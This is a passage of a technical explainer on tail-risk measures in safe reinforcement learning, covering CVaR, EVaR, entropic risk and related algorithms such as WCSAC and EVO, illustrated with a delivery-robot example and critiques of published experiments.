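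CVaR is never below the mean or VaR. If a robot's CVaR at α = 5% is at most 30, its expected cost is therefore also at most 30, and its cost exceeds 30 in at most 5% of runs. If costs are never negative, a CVaR limit of d also gives a stronger form of Markov's inequality, P(C ≥ kd) ≤ α/k for any k above 1. The robot's cost can then reach 300 or more in at most 0.5% of runs, compared with up to 10% if only its expected cost were limited to 30.

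CVaR is still an average over the tail, so it can obscure a rare disaster. A robot that incurs a cost of 14,000 once in 10,000 runs and nothing otherwise also has a CVaR of 28.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition above requires the planner to find the worst runs before averaging them. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that a minimisation gives the same number:

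CVaR(C) = min over z of [ z + E[(C − z)⁺] / α ],

where (C − z)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds z, or zero if it does not.

To see why, raise z by a small amount ε. The first term rises by ε and the second falls by ε × P(C > z)/α. The sum therefore falls while the share of runs that cost more than z is above α, and rises once that share is below α. This puts the minimum at z = VaR. There, the second term is the average excess over VaR within the worst α share of runs. Adding the first term, VaR, gives the average cost of those runs, which is CVaR.

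For the delivery robot, z = 0 gives 1.9/0.05 = 38, z = 10 gives 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28, and z = 30 gives 30 + 0.7/0.05 = 44. The minimum is 28, at z = 10, which is the robot's VaR. Every other z gives an upper bound on CVaR, so if the bracket is below the limit for at least one z, CVaR is also below it.

The policy with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest VaR. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, an agent chooses between a guaranteed cost of 0.5 and a coin toss with a cost of either 0 or 2. At α = 50%, the guaranteed cost has the lower CVaR (0.5 compared with 2), but the coin toss has the lower VaR (0 compared with 0.5).

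### Planning with the accumulated cost in the state

The formula also makes exact planning possible. Bäuerle and Ott want the policy π with the lowest CVaR of total cost, and they swap the two minimisations:

min over π of CVaR(C) = min over z of [ z + (1/α) min over π of E[(C − z)⁺] ].

For a fixed z, the inner problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem in which the only cost is the excess at the end of the run. The planner can solve it by adding one variable s to the state, the allowance that remains before costs start to count. The allowance starts at z. After a cost c it becomes (s − c)/γ, or simply s − c if there is no discounting. With n decisions left in state x, the Bellman equation is

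Vₙ(x, s) = min over a of γ E[ Vₙ₋₁(x′, (s − c)/γ) ], with V₀(x, s) = max(−s, 0).

One table of values covers every starting allowance z, so the planner only has to compare z + V(x₀, z)/α for different z, where x₀ is the initial state. The best z is the VaR of the optimal policy. If undiscounted costs come in multiples of 10, the planner only needs to check multiples of 10.

The optimal policy depends on history because the best action depends on how much of the allowance remains. Suppose the delivery robot starts with an allowance of 20. For the last leg of its run, it can take a corridor that always costs 10, or a shortcut that costs 30 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. If the run has cost 10 so far, the corridor is better because it brings the total to exactly 20, an excess of 0, while the shortcut has an expected excess of 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the run has already cost 20, the shortcut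 is better because its expected excess is 0.2 × 30 = 6, while the corridor's excess is 10.

The policy needs only the state, the time and the allowance s, not the full history. Once s is negative, every further unit of cost adds one unit of excess, so the agent minimises expected remaining cost. This avoids the flaw, noted earlier, of a limit on P(C > 30).

The agent's attitude to risk thus changes during a run, which can look inconsistent. Bäuerle and Ott suggest an interpretation that removes the inconsistency, in which the operator expresses caution through the starting allowance z instead of the tail level α. The original plan then remains optimal from every later point in the run, provided that the allowance reflects how much of it the agent has used.

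The idea of adding such a variable is much older than CVaR planning. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to at least 1977, when a paper on expected utility proposed a "summary space". *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) adapts the idea to undiscounted costs. Its method rounds the accumulated cost to a finite set of values, adds a step counter, and ends every run after a fixed number of steps. The planner can then work with visit frequencies, as in the linear program for a constrained MDP. More steps and finer rounding make the answer as accurate as desired.

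The extra variable has to match the cost that matters. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) measures the harm in a run by its worst moment, such as the highest water level, so the state records the running maximum instead of the sum. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also uses an extra variable, which tracks accumulated cost at every stage. As with chance constraints on total cost, the extra variable makes the problem larger. Tracking the tail level instead of the cost can lead to the wrong policy.

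### Policy gradients with a CVaR constraint

Larger problems call for learning. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, minimise an expected cost E[G] while keeping the CVaR of a second cost C at or below a limit d. They combine the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

L = E[G] + λ ( z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α − d ).

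Their policy-gradient algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and record G and C for each run.
2. Raise z if more than a share α of the runs cost at least z, and lower it if fewer did. This moves z towards VaR.
3. Give each run the score G + (λ/α)(C − z)⁺, and change the policy so that the actions in high-scoring runs become less likely.
4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above d, and lower it otherwise.

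The step sizes differ so that z adapts fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. Each quantity can then be updated as if the faster ones had already settled. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if runs have a bounded length, some policy keeps CVaR strictly below the limit, and certain other conditions hold.

The algorithm updates only after complete runs, which makes its gradient estimates noisy when runs are long. Chow and colleagues therefore also offer actor-critic versions. The critic learns the expected score from each combination of state and remaining allowance and updates after every step, and the actor can use the allowance to choose its action. The convergence proof for these versions assumes that the agent draws its samples from the discounted visit frequencies, but an agent that simply follows its policy doesn't sample this way.

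They tested both kinds on a buyer who watches a price that starts at 1 and, at each step, either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves. Waiting costs 0.1 a step, and the process ends by step 20. They set the tail level at 5% and limited either CVaR or VaR to 3. Each row below averages 10,000 runs of a trained policy.

| Method | Expected cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no risk limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
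| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no risk limit | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

The chance-constrained actor-critic met its limit, with a VaR of 2.3, but the average cost of its worst 5% of runs was 4.0. The CVaR version had a much lower tail cost and a lower expected cost. The lower expected cost must come from the training, because a CVaR limit of 3 is stricter than a VaR limit of 3 and so cannot improve the best achievable expected cost.

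The CVaR policy gradient was far more cautious than its limit required. It ended at a CVaR of 2.0 under a limit of 3, and its expected cost was 70% higher than without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and suggest mixing the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one until CVaR reaches the limit. This would work, but a random mixture's CVaR can exceed the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, so an engineer should find the proportion by simulation.

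Their second experiment, on an advertising simulator, is hard to interpret. The actor-critic with a CVaR limit averaged 0.253 discounted clicks per user, and the reported average for the worst 5% of users is 0.137. Each click counts for more than 0.7 after discounting, so an overall average of 0.253 means that most users never clicked, and the average for the worst 5% should be zero.

### Why the tail is expensive to learn from

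The main weakness of CVaR learning is that few runs provide information about how to reduce the tail. The risk term (C − z)⁺ in step 3 is zero for every run that costs less than z. In a batch of 1,000 runs, only about 50 provide this information at α = 5%, and only about one does at α = 0.1%. The other runs still help to reduce the expected cost E[G].

The delivery robot example shows how noisy the result can be. Suppose a learner estimates CVaR from 100 runs by averaging the five worst. In 37% of such batches no run crashes, and the estimate is usually 10. In another 37% one run crashes, and the estimate is usually 28, the correct value. In the remaining 26% at least two crash, and the estimate is 46 or more. With a limit of 30, λ would rise after about a quarter of the batches and fall after the rest, even though the policy had not changed.

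One remedy is importance sampling, in which the learner makes bad runs more common in simulation and then gives them less weight. For example, if a simulator raises the probability of a crash from 1% to 20%, a batch of 100 runs has about 20 crashes instead of one. A weight of 1/20 on each crash, and about 1.24 on every other run, keeps the estimates correct on average. Chow and colleagues list importance sampling as future work. The method requires an engineer who knows which accidents to make more likely and a simulator that can do so. Engineers don't have that control when a robot trains in a real building.

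A learner can also get more from the runs it has. A critic that updates at every step, as in the actor-critic methods above, reduces the variance of the gradient. An off-policy algorithm can reuse runs from earlier policies, including any that ended in a crash. The learner can also assume a shape for the cost distribution, so that ordinary runs help to estimate the tail too.

### A safety critic that estimates the cost distribution

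This third approach belongs to distributional RL, in which the critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost instead of its mean. In the distributional Bellman equation, the future cost from a state and action has the same distribution as the immediate cost plus γ times the future cost from the next state and action. The critic can represent this distribution by, for example, a list of quantiles or the parameters of a standard distribution.

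Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, chose a normal distribution. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions so that it keeps exploring. One network estimates the mean Q of the future cost and another its variance V. CVaR then follows from a formula:

CVaR = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α,

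where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor that multiplies the standard deviation √V is 0.2 at α = 0.9, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 1.8 at α = 0.1. The rest is a Lagrangian method with this estimate in place of the expected cost.

The constraint applies at every step to the cost still to come, unlike a limit on the CVaR of a whole run. The agent's state does not include the cost so far, so an agent that has already incurred a high cost has the same limit on future cost as one that has incurred a low cost.

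The 2021 experiments used Safety Gym, a suite of simulated navigation tasks in which a simple robot must reach a goal. Each step in a hazardous area adds 1 to the cost. Yang and colleagues set a limit of 15 and trained every agent for three million steps with three random seeds, in one environment with a fixed layout and one with a random layout. They then made 300 test runs in the fixed layout.

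| Agent | Expected cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost, met its limit, but the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 141.8, more than twice the figure for the agent with no limit. Those runs account for nearly all of SAC-Lagrangian's expected cost, since 0.1 × 141.8 is 14.2. Of the six agents, only WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the average cost of its worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return.

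These results are stronger evidence against expected-cost limits than for the accuracy of the critic. The figure of 14.3 comes from the 30 worst test runs, which are too few to establish that the true CVaR is below 15. The other two WCSAC agents were much too cautious. The one trained at α = 0.5, for instance, had a CVaR of 3.6 at that level under a limit of 15, so it probably earned less reward than the limit would have allowed.

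The normal approximation, which badly underestimated violations on EcoAnt, also understates the delivery robot's tail. The robot's cost has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 10.27. At α = 5%, the approximation gives a CVaR of 23 instead of 28. At α = 1%, it gives 29.3, which is within the limit of 30, but the worst 1% of runs are all crashes and the true CVaR is 100. Yang and colleagues leave other ways of modelling the distribution to future work.

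### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a curve to the tail alone. Their algorithm, EVO, relies on a result from extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a variable exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

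The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large values become rare. Unlike a normal curve, whose tail is always thin, this curve can have a thick tail if that fits the data better.

In each round, EVO collects runs and uses their mean cost as the threshold. It fits the curve to the costs above that threshold and uses it to estimate a high quantile q of the excess. It then updates the policy as CPO does, but with the stricter constraint that expected cost plus q must be at most d. If the mean is 15 and q is 12, the sum of 27 exceeds a limit of 25, even though the mean is below it.

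EVO takes two further steps to address the shortage of tail data. It adds samples from earlier policies to the fit, weighted by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions. During training, it also replays samples more often if their rewards or costs are extreme.

EVO limits a quantile of the cost, as VaR does, rather than the average beyond it, so the severity of the worst runs matters only through its effect on the fitted curve. The "zero-violation" guarantee covers only the expected cost of the next policy, and individual runs can still exceed the limit. The guarantee holds only if q is at least as large as the slack in CPO's bound. With the values used earlier to illustrate that bound, q would have to be at least 140, which is impossible under a limit of 25. In practice, EVO raises q when the expected cost is above the limit and lowers q when the cost is below.

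The case for EVO therefore depends on its experiments. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six seeds. In four tasks, a point robot or a car has to reach goals or drive in circles. In the other four, a body has to run or swim under a speed limit. The main baselines were CPO, WCSAC and two methods that add safety information to the state, Sauté and Simmer. The score is the average return during training divided by the share of episodes that broke the cost limit (plus a small constant). Scores are scaled so that the five methods' scores add up to about 1 on each task, so the average is about 0.2.

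| Task | EVO | Best baseline | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal | 0.267 | 0.212 (Simmer) | 0.163 |
| Car, circle | 0.237 | 0.229 (Sauté) | 0.156 |
| Point, goal | 0.275 | 0.192 (Sauté) | 0.172 |
| Point, circle | 0.236 | 0.211 (WCSAC) | 0.211 |
| Ant | 0.250 | 0.245 (Sauté) | 0.129 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.233 | 0.231 (Sauté) | 0.146 |
| Humanoid | 0.219 | 0.214 (Simmer) | 0.186 |
| Swimmer | 0.213 | 0.214 (Sauté) | 0.180 |

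EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was large on the two goal tasks and very small on the speed-limit tasks, but the scores have no error bars. WCSAC substantially exceeded the limit on the car-circle and half-cheetah tasks, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its neglect of extreme samples. Two Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, also frequently exceeded the limit.

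The score mixes return and safety, so it does not show how often each method broke the limit, and the learning curves plot only average cost. Neither measures how bad the worst runs were, so the results cannot show whether EVO achieves a lower CVaR than a method that limits CVaR directly.

On the two tasks that Gao and colleagues timed, CPO took eleven and a half hours and EVO took about half an hour longer, with less than ten seconds of the extra time spent fitting the tail. Removing the samples from earlier policies made the fit more variable, and removing the prioritised replay reduced performance. EVO met the cost limit with as few as 10 samples for the fit on the point-circle task, and with more than 20 on the point-goal task.

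Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may fit poorly when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones. The delivery robot has the opposite problem, because its crashes cost ten times as much as its delays. A curve fitted to a batch without a crash would extrapolate from delays, and nothing in the data would indicate that a cost of 100 was possible.

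## What is EVaR, and what does its confidence level mean?

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is a risk measure that weights costs exponentially, so a rare disaster raises EVaR far more than CVaR. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) presented it as the tightest upper bound on VaR and CVaR that can be obtained from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities. At α = 5%, the delivery robot and the robot that incurs a cost of 14,000 once in 10,000 runs both have a CVaR of 28, but their EVaRs are about 77 and 5,600, respectively.

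### Deriving EVaR from the Chernoff bound

For any β above 0, exp(β(C − d)) is at least 1 when the cost C is at least d, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore never below the probability that the cost reaches d:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(β(C − d))].

This is the Chernoff inequality. An operator who will accept a failure probability of α can set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for d. Taking logarithms gives ln E[exp(βC)] − βd = ln α, so

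d = (1/β) ( ln E[exp(βC)] + ln(1/α) ).

Each β gives a different d, and in every case the cost exceeds d with probability at most α. EVaR is the lowest of these levels:

EVaR(C) = min over β > 0 of (1/β) ( ln E[exp(βC)] + ln(1/α) ).

For the delivery robot, E[exp(βC)] is 0.90 + 0.09 exp(10β) + 0.01 exp(100β), and at α = 5% the term ln(1/α) is 2.996. The formula gives 302 at β = 0.01, 78.5 at β = 0.05 and 84.0 at β = 0.1. The minimum is 77.0, at β ≈ 0.0586.

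Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017) show in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* that no finite β gives the minimum if and only if the worst outcome has a probability of at least α. EVaR then equals the worst case, so the delivery robot's EVaR is 100 at any tail level up to 1%. EVaR also needs E[exp(βC)] to be finite for some β. A log-normal cost doesn't meet this condition, so its EVaR is infinite even though its CVaR is finite. EVaR is always finite if the length of a run and the cost of each step are bounded.

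If EVaR is at most d, the cost exceeds d with probability at most α. An EVaR limit also restricts larger losses much more tightly than a CVaR limit does. For costs that are never negative and any k above 1,

P(C ≥ kd) ≤ αᵏ.

If the cost C is never negative and its EVaR is at most d, the probability that C is kd or more is at most αᵏ for any k ≥ 1. At the β that gives the minimum in the definition of EVaR, the Chernoff bound on P(C ≥ kd) is at most α exp(−β(k − 1)d). Since ln E[exp(βC)] cannot be negative, EVaR can only be as low as d if β is at least ln(1/α)/d, and substituting that value gives αᵏ. With a limit of 30 and α = 5%, a cost of 60 or more can occur in at most 0.25% of runs, compared with 2.5% under a CVaR limit and 50% under a limit on expected cost.

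### A safe substitute for a chance constraint

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) had already derived the same condition in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, starting from chance constraints. Chance constraints are often hard to compute, and the set of designs that satisfy one may not be convex, so a blend of two acceptable designs can be unacceptable. They therefore looked for a convex condition that is easy to check and guarantees that the chance constraint holds.

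Their method starts with a function ψ that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and higher values for positive inputs. The average of ψ(β(C − d)) is at least P(C > d) for every positive β, so if it is at most α for some β, the chance constraint holds. Two choices of ψ matter here:

- With ψ(z) = exp(z), the condition is EVaR(C) ≤ d. Nemirovski and Shapiro call this the Bernstein approximation.
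- With ψ(z) = max(1 + z, 0), the condition is CVaR(C) ≤ d. Apart from rescaling, no permitted ψ is lower, so this is the least cautious condition that the method can produce.

Pinter had earlier used the exponential version with β fixed in advance. Nemirovski and Shapiro made β a variable and kept the problem convex, so a solver can choose the design and the best β together.

The more cautious condition is worth accepting because it can be easier to compute. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so for independent costs ln E[exp(βC)] is a sum of separate terms, one for each cost. Suppose a machine has 100 independent parts, each of which either works or fails at its own cost. For a given β, computing EVaR requires 100 averages of two numbers each, whereas CVaR depends on the distribution of the total cost, which can take 2¹⁰⁰ different values. Ahmadi-Javid reports a broad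 class of problems that are intractable with CVaR but efficiently solvable with EVaR. The costs of successive steps in an MDP are usually not independent, so this shortcut does not apply directly, but the exponential has a related property that helps with step-by-step planning.

Nemirovski and Shapiro measured how conservative the approximation is on an invented investment problem with 64 risky assets and cash. The goal was to find the highest profit target that a portfolio would miss with probability at most 5%. The Bernstein solution had a target of 5.86% and missed it in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. They then raised α in the formula for as long as simulation still confirmed a true risk of at most 5%. With the best setting, α = 0.3, the target rose to 6.89% and was missed in 4.3% of simulations. They estimated that no portfolio could meet the 5% limit with a target above 7.99%.

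This tuning works only if failures happen often enough in simulation to count them. For a target of one failure in a million runs, an engineer would have to use the untuned condition, even though it is conservative.

### The entropic risk measure and its two defects

The first part of the EVaR formula is the entropic risk measure (ERM):

ERM_β(C) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)].

Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler note that the same formula appears in insurance mathematics as a rule for setting premiums, where β is the insurer's aversion to risk. ERM approaches the expected cost as β goes to 0 and the worst case as β grows. For the delivery robot, ERM is 2.6 at β = 0.01, 18.6 at β = 0.05 and 54.0 at β = 0.1.

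ERM's first defect is that its rankings depend on the unit of cost. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, warn that a decision-maker who uses ERM may prefer one option when profits are in dollars and the other when they are in cents. The same reversal occurs if we compare the delivery robot with one that costs exactly 10 euros in every run, using a β of 0.01 for both units. In euros, the delivery robot has an ERM of 2.6 and the alternative 10, so the delivery robot looks safer. In cents, the figures are about 9,540 and 1,000, so the alternative looks safer.

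The explanation is a scaling rule. For any positive k,

ERM_β(kC) = k × ERM_{kβ}(C),

so the switch to cents has the same effect as making β a hundred times larger. Dividing β by 100 would restore the original ranking, but the designer has to remember to do so. It also means that a β that worked well on one task says little about the right β for a task with larger or smaller costs.

The second defect is that β has no direct interpretation as a probability. If a robot's ERM is at most 30, its cost may still exceed 30 in nearly every run, because a few low-cost runs can keep the exponential average down. In that case, the Chernoff inequality only bounds the probability of exceeding 30 by 1. Someone choosing β, such as Prashanth and Fu's traffic engineer, therefore has to guess.

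EVaR removes both defects because its formula determines β. The designer chooses α instead, which is a limit on a probability whatever the unit of cost. If every cost is multiplied by k, the best β is divided by k and EVaR is multiplied by k. In cents, the delivery robot's EVaR is 7,705, at β ≈ 0.000586. When the cost distribution is known, finding β takes little extra work because it is a search over one number. A planner has to search over both β and the policy, because the cost distribution changes with the policy.

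### The worst case within a divergence budget

ERM and EVaR can also be described as the outcome of a game against an imaginary adversary who changes the model's probabilities. Let P be the distribution of costs in the model and Q the adversary's version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln(Q/P) ],

where E_Q is the average under Q. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, describe the difference between the two measures as one between a soft penalty and a hard limit:

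ERM_β(C) = max over Q of [ E_Q(C) − KL(Q‖P)/β ],

EVaR(C) = max over Q of E_Q(C), subject to KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/α).

ERM penalises the adversary by 1/β for each unit of divergence from P but doesn't limit the total divergence. EVaR instead sets a fixed limit of ln(1/α), which is 3.0 at α = 5%. The penalty rate 1/β is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, which is why EVaR's first formula has a minimisation over β.

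CVaR has a similar form but restricts the adversary differently. No outcome can be more than 1/α times as likely under Q as under P, which is 20 times at α = 5%. The table shows the worst distribution for the delivery robot under each restriction.

| Cost of a run | Model | Worst case for CVaR | Worst case for EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 19.8% |
| 10 (delay) | 9% | 80% | 3.5% |
| 100 (crash) | 1% | 20% | 76.7% |
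| Expected cost | 1.9 | 28 | 77.0 |

CVaR's adversary raises the crash probability from 1% to 20%, the most it is allowed, and assigns the remaining 80% to delays. EVaR's adversary raises the crash probability to about 77%. According to Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, the worst distribution for EVaR multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(βC)/E[exp(βC)], where β is the value that minimises the first formula. This factor is 77 for a crash and 0.4 for a delay, so delays become rarer. Neither adversary can introduce an outcome that has zero probability under the model.

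The two restrictions imply that CVaR never exceeds EVaR at the same α. If Q/P is at most 1/α for every outcome, the average of ln(Q/P) is at most ln(1/α). EVaR therefore allows every distribution that CVaR allows, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. In the table, CVaR's worst case has a divergence of 2.35, which is below EVaR's limit of ln(1/α).

EVaR is the tightest upper bound on CVaR that comes from the Chernoff inequality. Ahmadipour and Garivier also call it the tightest coherent upper bound on CVaR, which is too strong, because CVaR is itself coherent and no upper bound can be tighter than CVaR itself.

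CVaR and EVaR are the two ends of a family of risk measures. Zou (2026), in *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*, reviews this family, which generalises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to

min over z of [ z + ( E[((C − z)⁺)ᵖ] / α )^(1/p) ].

With p = 1 this is CVaR, and as p increases it approaches EVaR. A larger p gives more weight to the size of the excess over z. For the delivery robot, p = 2 gives about 47, between CVaR's 28 and EVaR's 77. A designer who finds CVaR too lenient and EVaR too strict can choose a measure between them.

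### What α means in EVaR

CVaR depends only on the worst share α of runs. EVaR depends on all of them, because its adversary reweights every outcome smoothly. Suppose the delivery robot's zero-cost runs, 90% of the total, now cost 5 each. CVaR stays at 28 because the worst 5% of runs have not changed, while EVaR rises from about 77 to about 78.

For a broad class of costs that includes all continuous distributions, EVaR rises whenever some outcomes get worse and none gets better, while VaR and CVaR can stay the same. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017) count this sensitivity as an advantage in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*. An agent that minimises EVaR therefore always has some reason to reduce ordinary costs too.

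The smooth weights also change how risks add up. Suppose the delivery robot's cost has two parts: 10 for any incident, which happens in 10% of runs, and a further 90 if the incident is a crash. The second part occurs only when the first does, so neither offsets the other. Their CVaRs are 10 and 18, which add up to 28, the CVaR of the total. Their EVaRs are 10 and 69.1, which add up to 79.1, more than the EVaR of the total. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, used yes-or-no events like these to prove that EVaR lacks this additive property. Adding up the EVaRs of such layered harms therefore gives an upper bound on the total's EVaR, but not its exact value.

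In EVaR, α is an upper limit on the probability that the cost exceeds EVaR, and it also sets the adversary's budget, ln(1/α). Neither meaning implies that EVaR at 5% is about as cautious as CVaR at 5%.

### Equal confidence levels, unequal caution

A normal distribution gives a simple formula. If the cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then ln E[exp(βC)] is βμ + β²σ²/2. The best β is √(2 ln(1/α))/σ, and

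EVaR = μ + σ √(2 ln(1/α)).

The table compares the three measures for a normally distributed cost, in standard deviations above the mean, and for the delivery robot, in units of cost.

| α | Normal: VaR | Normal: CVaR | Normal: EVaR | Robot: VaR | Robot: CVaR | Robot: EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.798 | 1.177 | 0 | 3.8 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 1.282 | 1.755 | 2.146 | 0 | 19 | 64.5 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.063 | 2.448 | 10 | 28 | 77.0 |
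| 2% | 2.054 | 2.421 | 2.797 | 10 | 55 | 91.4 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 2.665 | 3.035 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh write that EVaR approximates CVaR "very closely" in many settings, and illustrate this with a sum of five normally distributed rewards. The claim is fair for normal distributions, where EVaR at α = 5% is 19% further above the mean than CVaR is, and the gap narrows as α decreases. They add that they know of no systematic analysis of the error. One is needed because the approximation can be poor, as with the delivery robot, whose EVaR at 5% is 2.75 times its CVaR.

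Other distributions fall in between. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* gives explicit EVaR formulas for several, including the exponential, Poisson and gamma distributions.

*Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* covers the exponential distribution. For an exponential cost with a mean of 1, CVaR is 4.0 and EVaR is 5.7 at the 5% level.

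The gap has no upper limit. Suppose that a disaster costs K, has a probability p below α, and is the only source of cost. CVaR is then Kp/α. A calculation by Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler implies that EVaR is at least

K × ln(1/α) / ln(1/p).

If the disaster goes from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, CVaR falls by a factor of 100, but this lower bound on EVaR only halves. EVaR is therefore a poor substitute for CVaR when an operator is worried about rare, severe accidents. Its extra caution is a fault unless the operator wants such accidents to count for more than their average cost.

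The delivery robot passes a CVaR limit of 30 at α = 5% but fails the same limit on EVaR by a wide margin. With the crash probability at 1%, it would pass the EVaR limit only if a crash cost no more than about 38.5, compared with 110 under the CVaR limit. If a crash still costs 100, its probability would have to fall to about four in a million, compared with the 1.1% that the CVaR limit allows.

EVaR is also a loose upper bound on the robot's VaR. At α = 5%, the VaR is 10 and the EVaR is 77. Markov's inequality (38) and Cantelli's inequality (47) both give tighter bounds. For a normally distributed cost, EVaR is tighter than Cantelli's bound, at 2.448 standard deviations above the mean compared with 4.36. Even then, if a robot's EVaR just meets the limit, its cost exceeds the limit in about 0.7% of runs rather than 5%.

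An operator could raise α to make EVaR less strict, but the α needed to match a given CVaR level depends on the cost distribution. To match CVaR at 5%, EVaR needs an α of about 12% for a normally distributed cost and about 51% for the delivery robot. The robot's EVaR falls to the limit of 30 only when α reaches about 47%. EVaR then guarantees only that the cost exceeds 30 in at most 47% of runs, although the true figure is 1%. Any stronger assurance would have to come from simulation, as it did for Nemirovski and Shapiro's portfolio.

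Ahmadipour and Garivier prove that if all the options' costs belong to the same one-parameter exponential family, such as the Poisson family, the option with the lowest mean also has the lowest EVaR. When the distributions differ in shape, comparing an EVaR agent with a CVaR agent at the same α varies the degree of caution as well as the method, so a lower crash rate for the EVaR agent may reflect only its stricter setting. A fair test would also tune each agent's α until both earn the same average reward.

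## Why can most tail-risk measures not be planned one step at a time?

The Bellman equation uses a single number to represent everything that follows a state. This is valid only if the risk measure has the tower property, which requires that

ρ(C) = ρ( ρ(C | s₁) ),

where ρ(C | s₁) is the risk of the run as assessed after the first step, when the agent has reached state s₁. Expected cost has this property, but CVaR, VaR and EVaR do not.

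Suppose the delivery robot has a warning light that comes on in the 10% of runs with an incident, before anyone can tell whether the incident is a delay or a crash. One incident in ten is a crash. The light does not change any cost or probability, so it should not change the risk. The table compares the risk of the whole run with the risk calculated in two stages, first separately for light on and light off, and then over those two values.

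| Measure | Light on | Light off | Risk in two stages | Risk of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 19 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| ERM, β = 0.05 | 55.9 | 0 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 28 |
| EVaR, α = 5% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 77.0 |

ERM passes this test because its logarithm and exponential cancel between the stages:

(1/β) ln E[ exp(β ERM(C | s₁)) ] = (1/β) ln E[ E[exp(βC) | s₁] ] = ERM(C).

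### What goes wrong without the tower property

The Bellman equation relies on three properties of the risk measure. The tower property lets the planner replace the rest of the run with its risk, and translation invariance lets it move the immediate cost outside the measure. Monotonicity ensures that a lower risk at one next state never raises the total risk, so the planner can choose the best action at each state separately.

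Without the tower property, the action with the lowest risk from a given state onwards can fail to minimize risk over the whole run. Suppose a robot reaches junction A or junction B with equal probability, and the tail level is 50%. From B, the rest of the run always costs 2. From A, the robot can take a corridor that always costs 2.5, or a shortcut that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At A, the shortcut has a CVaR of 2, so a step-by-step planner chooses it over the corridor. But over the whole run, the shortcut gives a CVaR of (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 2) / 0.5 = 2.8, while the corridor gives 2.5.

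The two assessments differ because they average over different runs. At A, the worst half of the shortcut's outcomes is mostly runs with zero cost, which lower the average. From the start, the worst half contains the same accidents, but the rest of it is runs through B with a cost of 2.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that a monotone and translation-invariant risk measure has the tower property if and only if any plan that is no riskier than another in every situation that can arise tomorrow is also no riskier today. CVaR violates this condition at the junctions, because the plan with the shortcut will be less risky at A and equally risky at B tomorrow, but is riskier today.

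### Only the entropic risk measure qualifies

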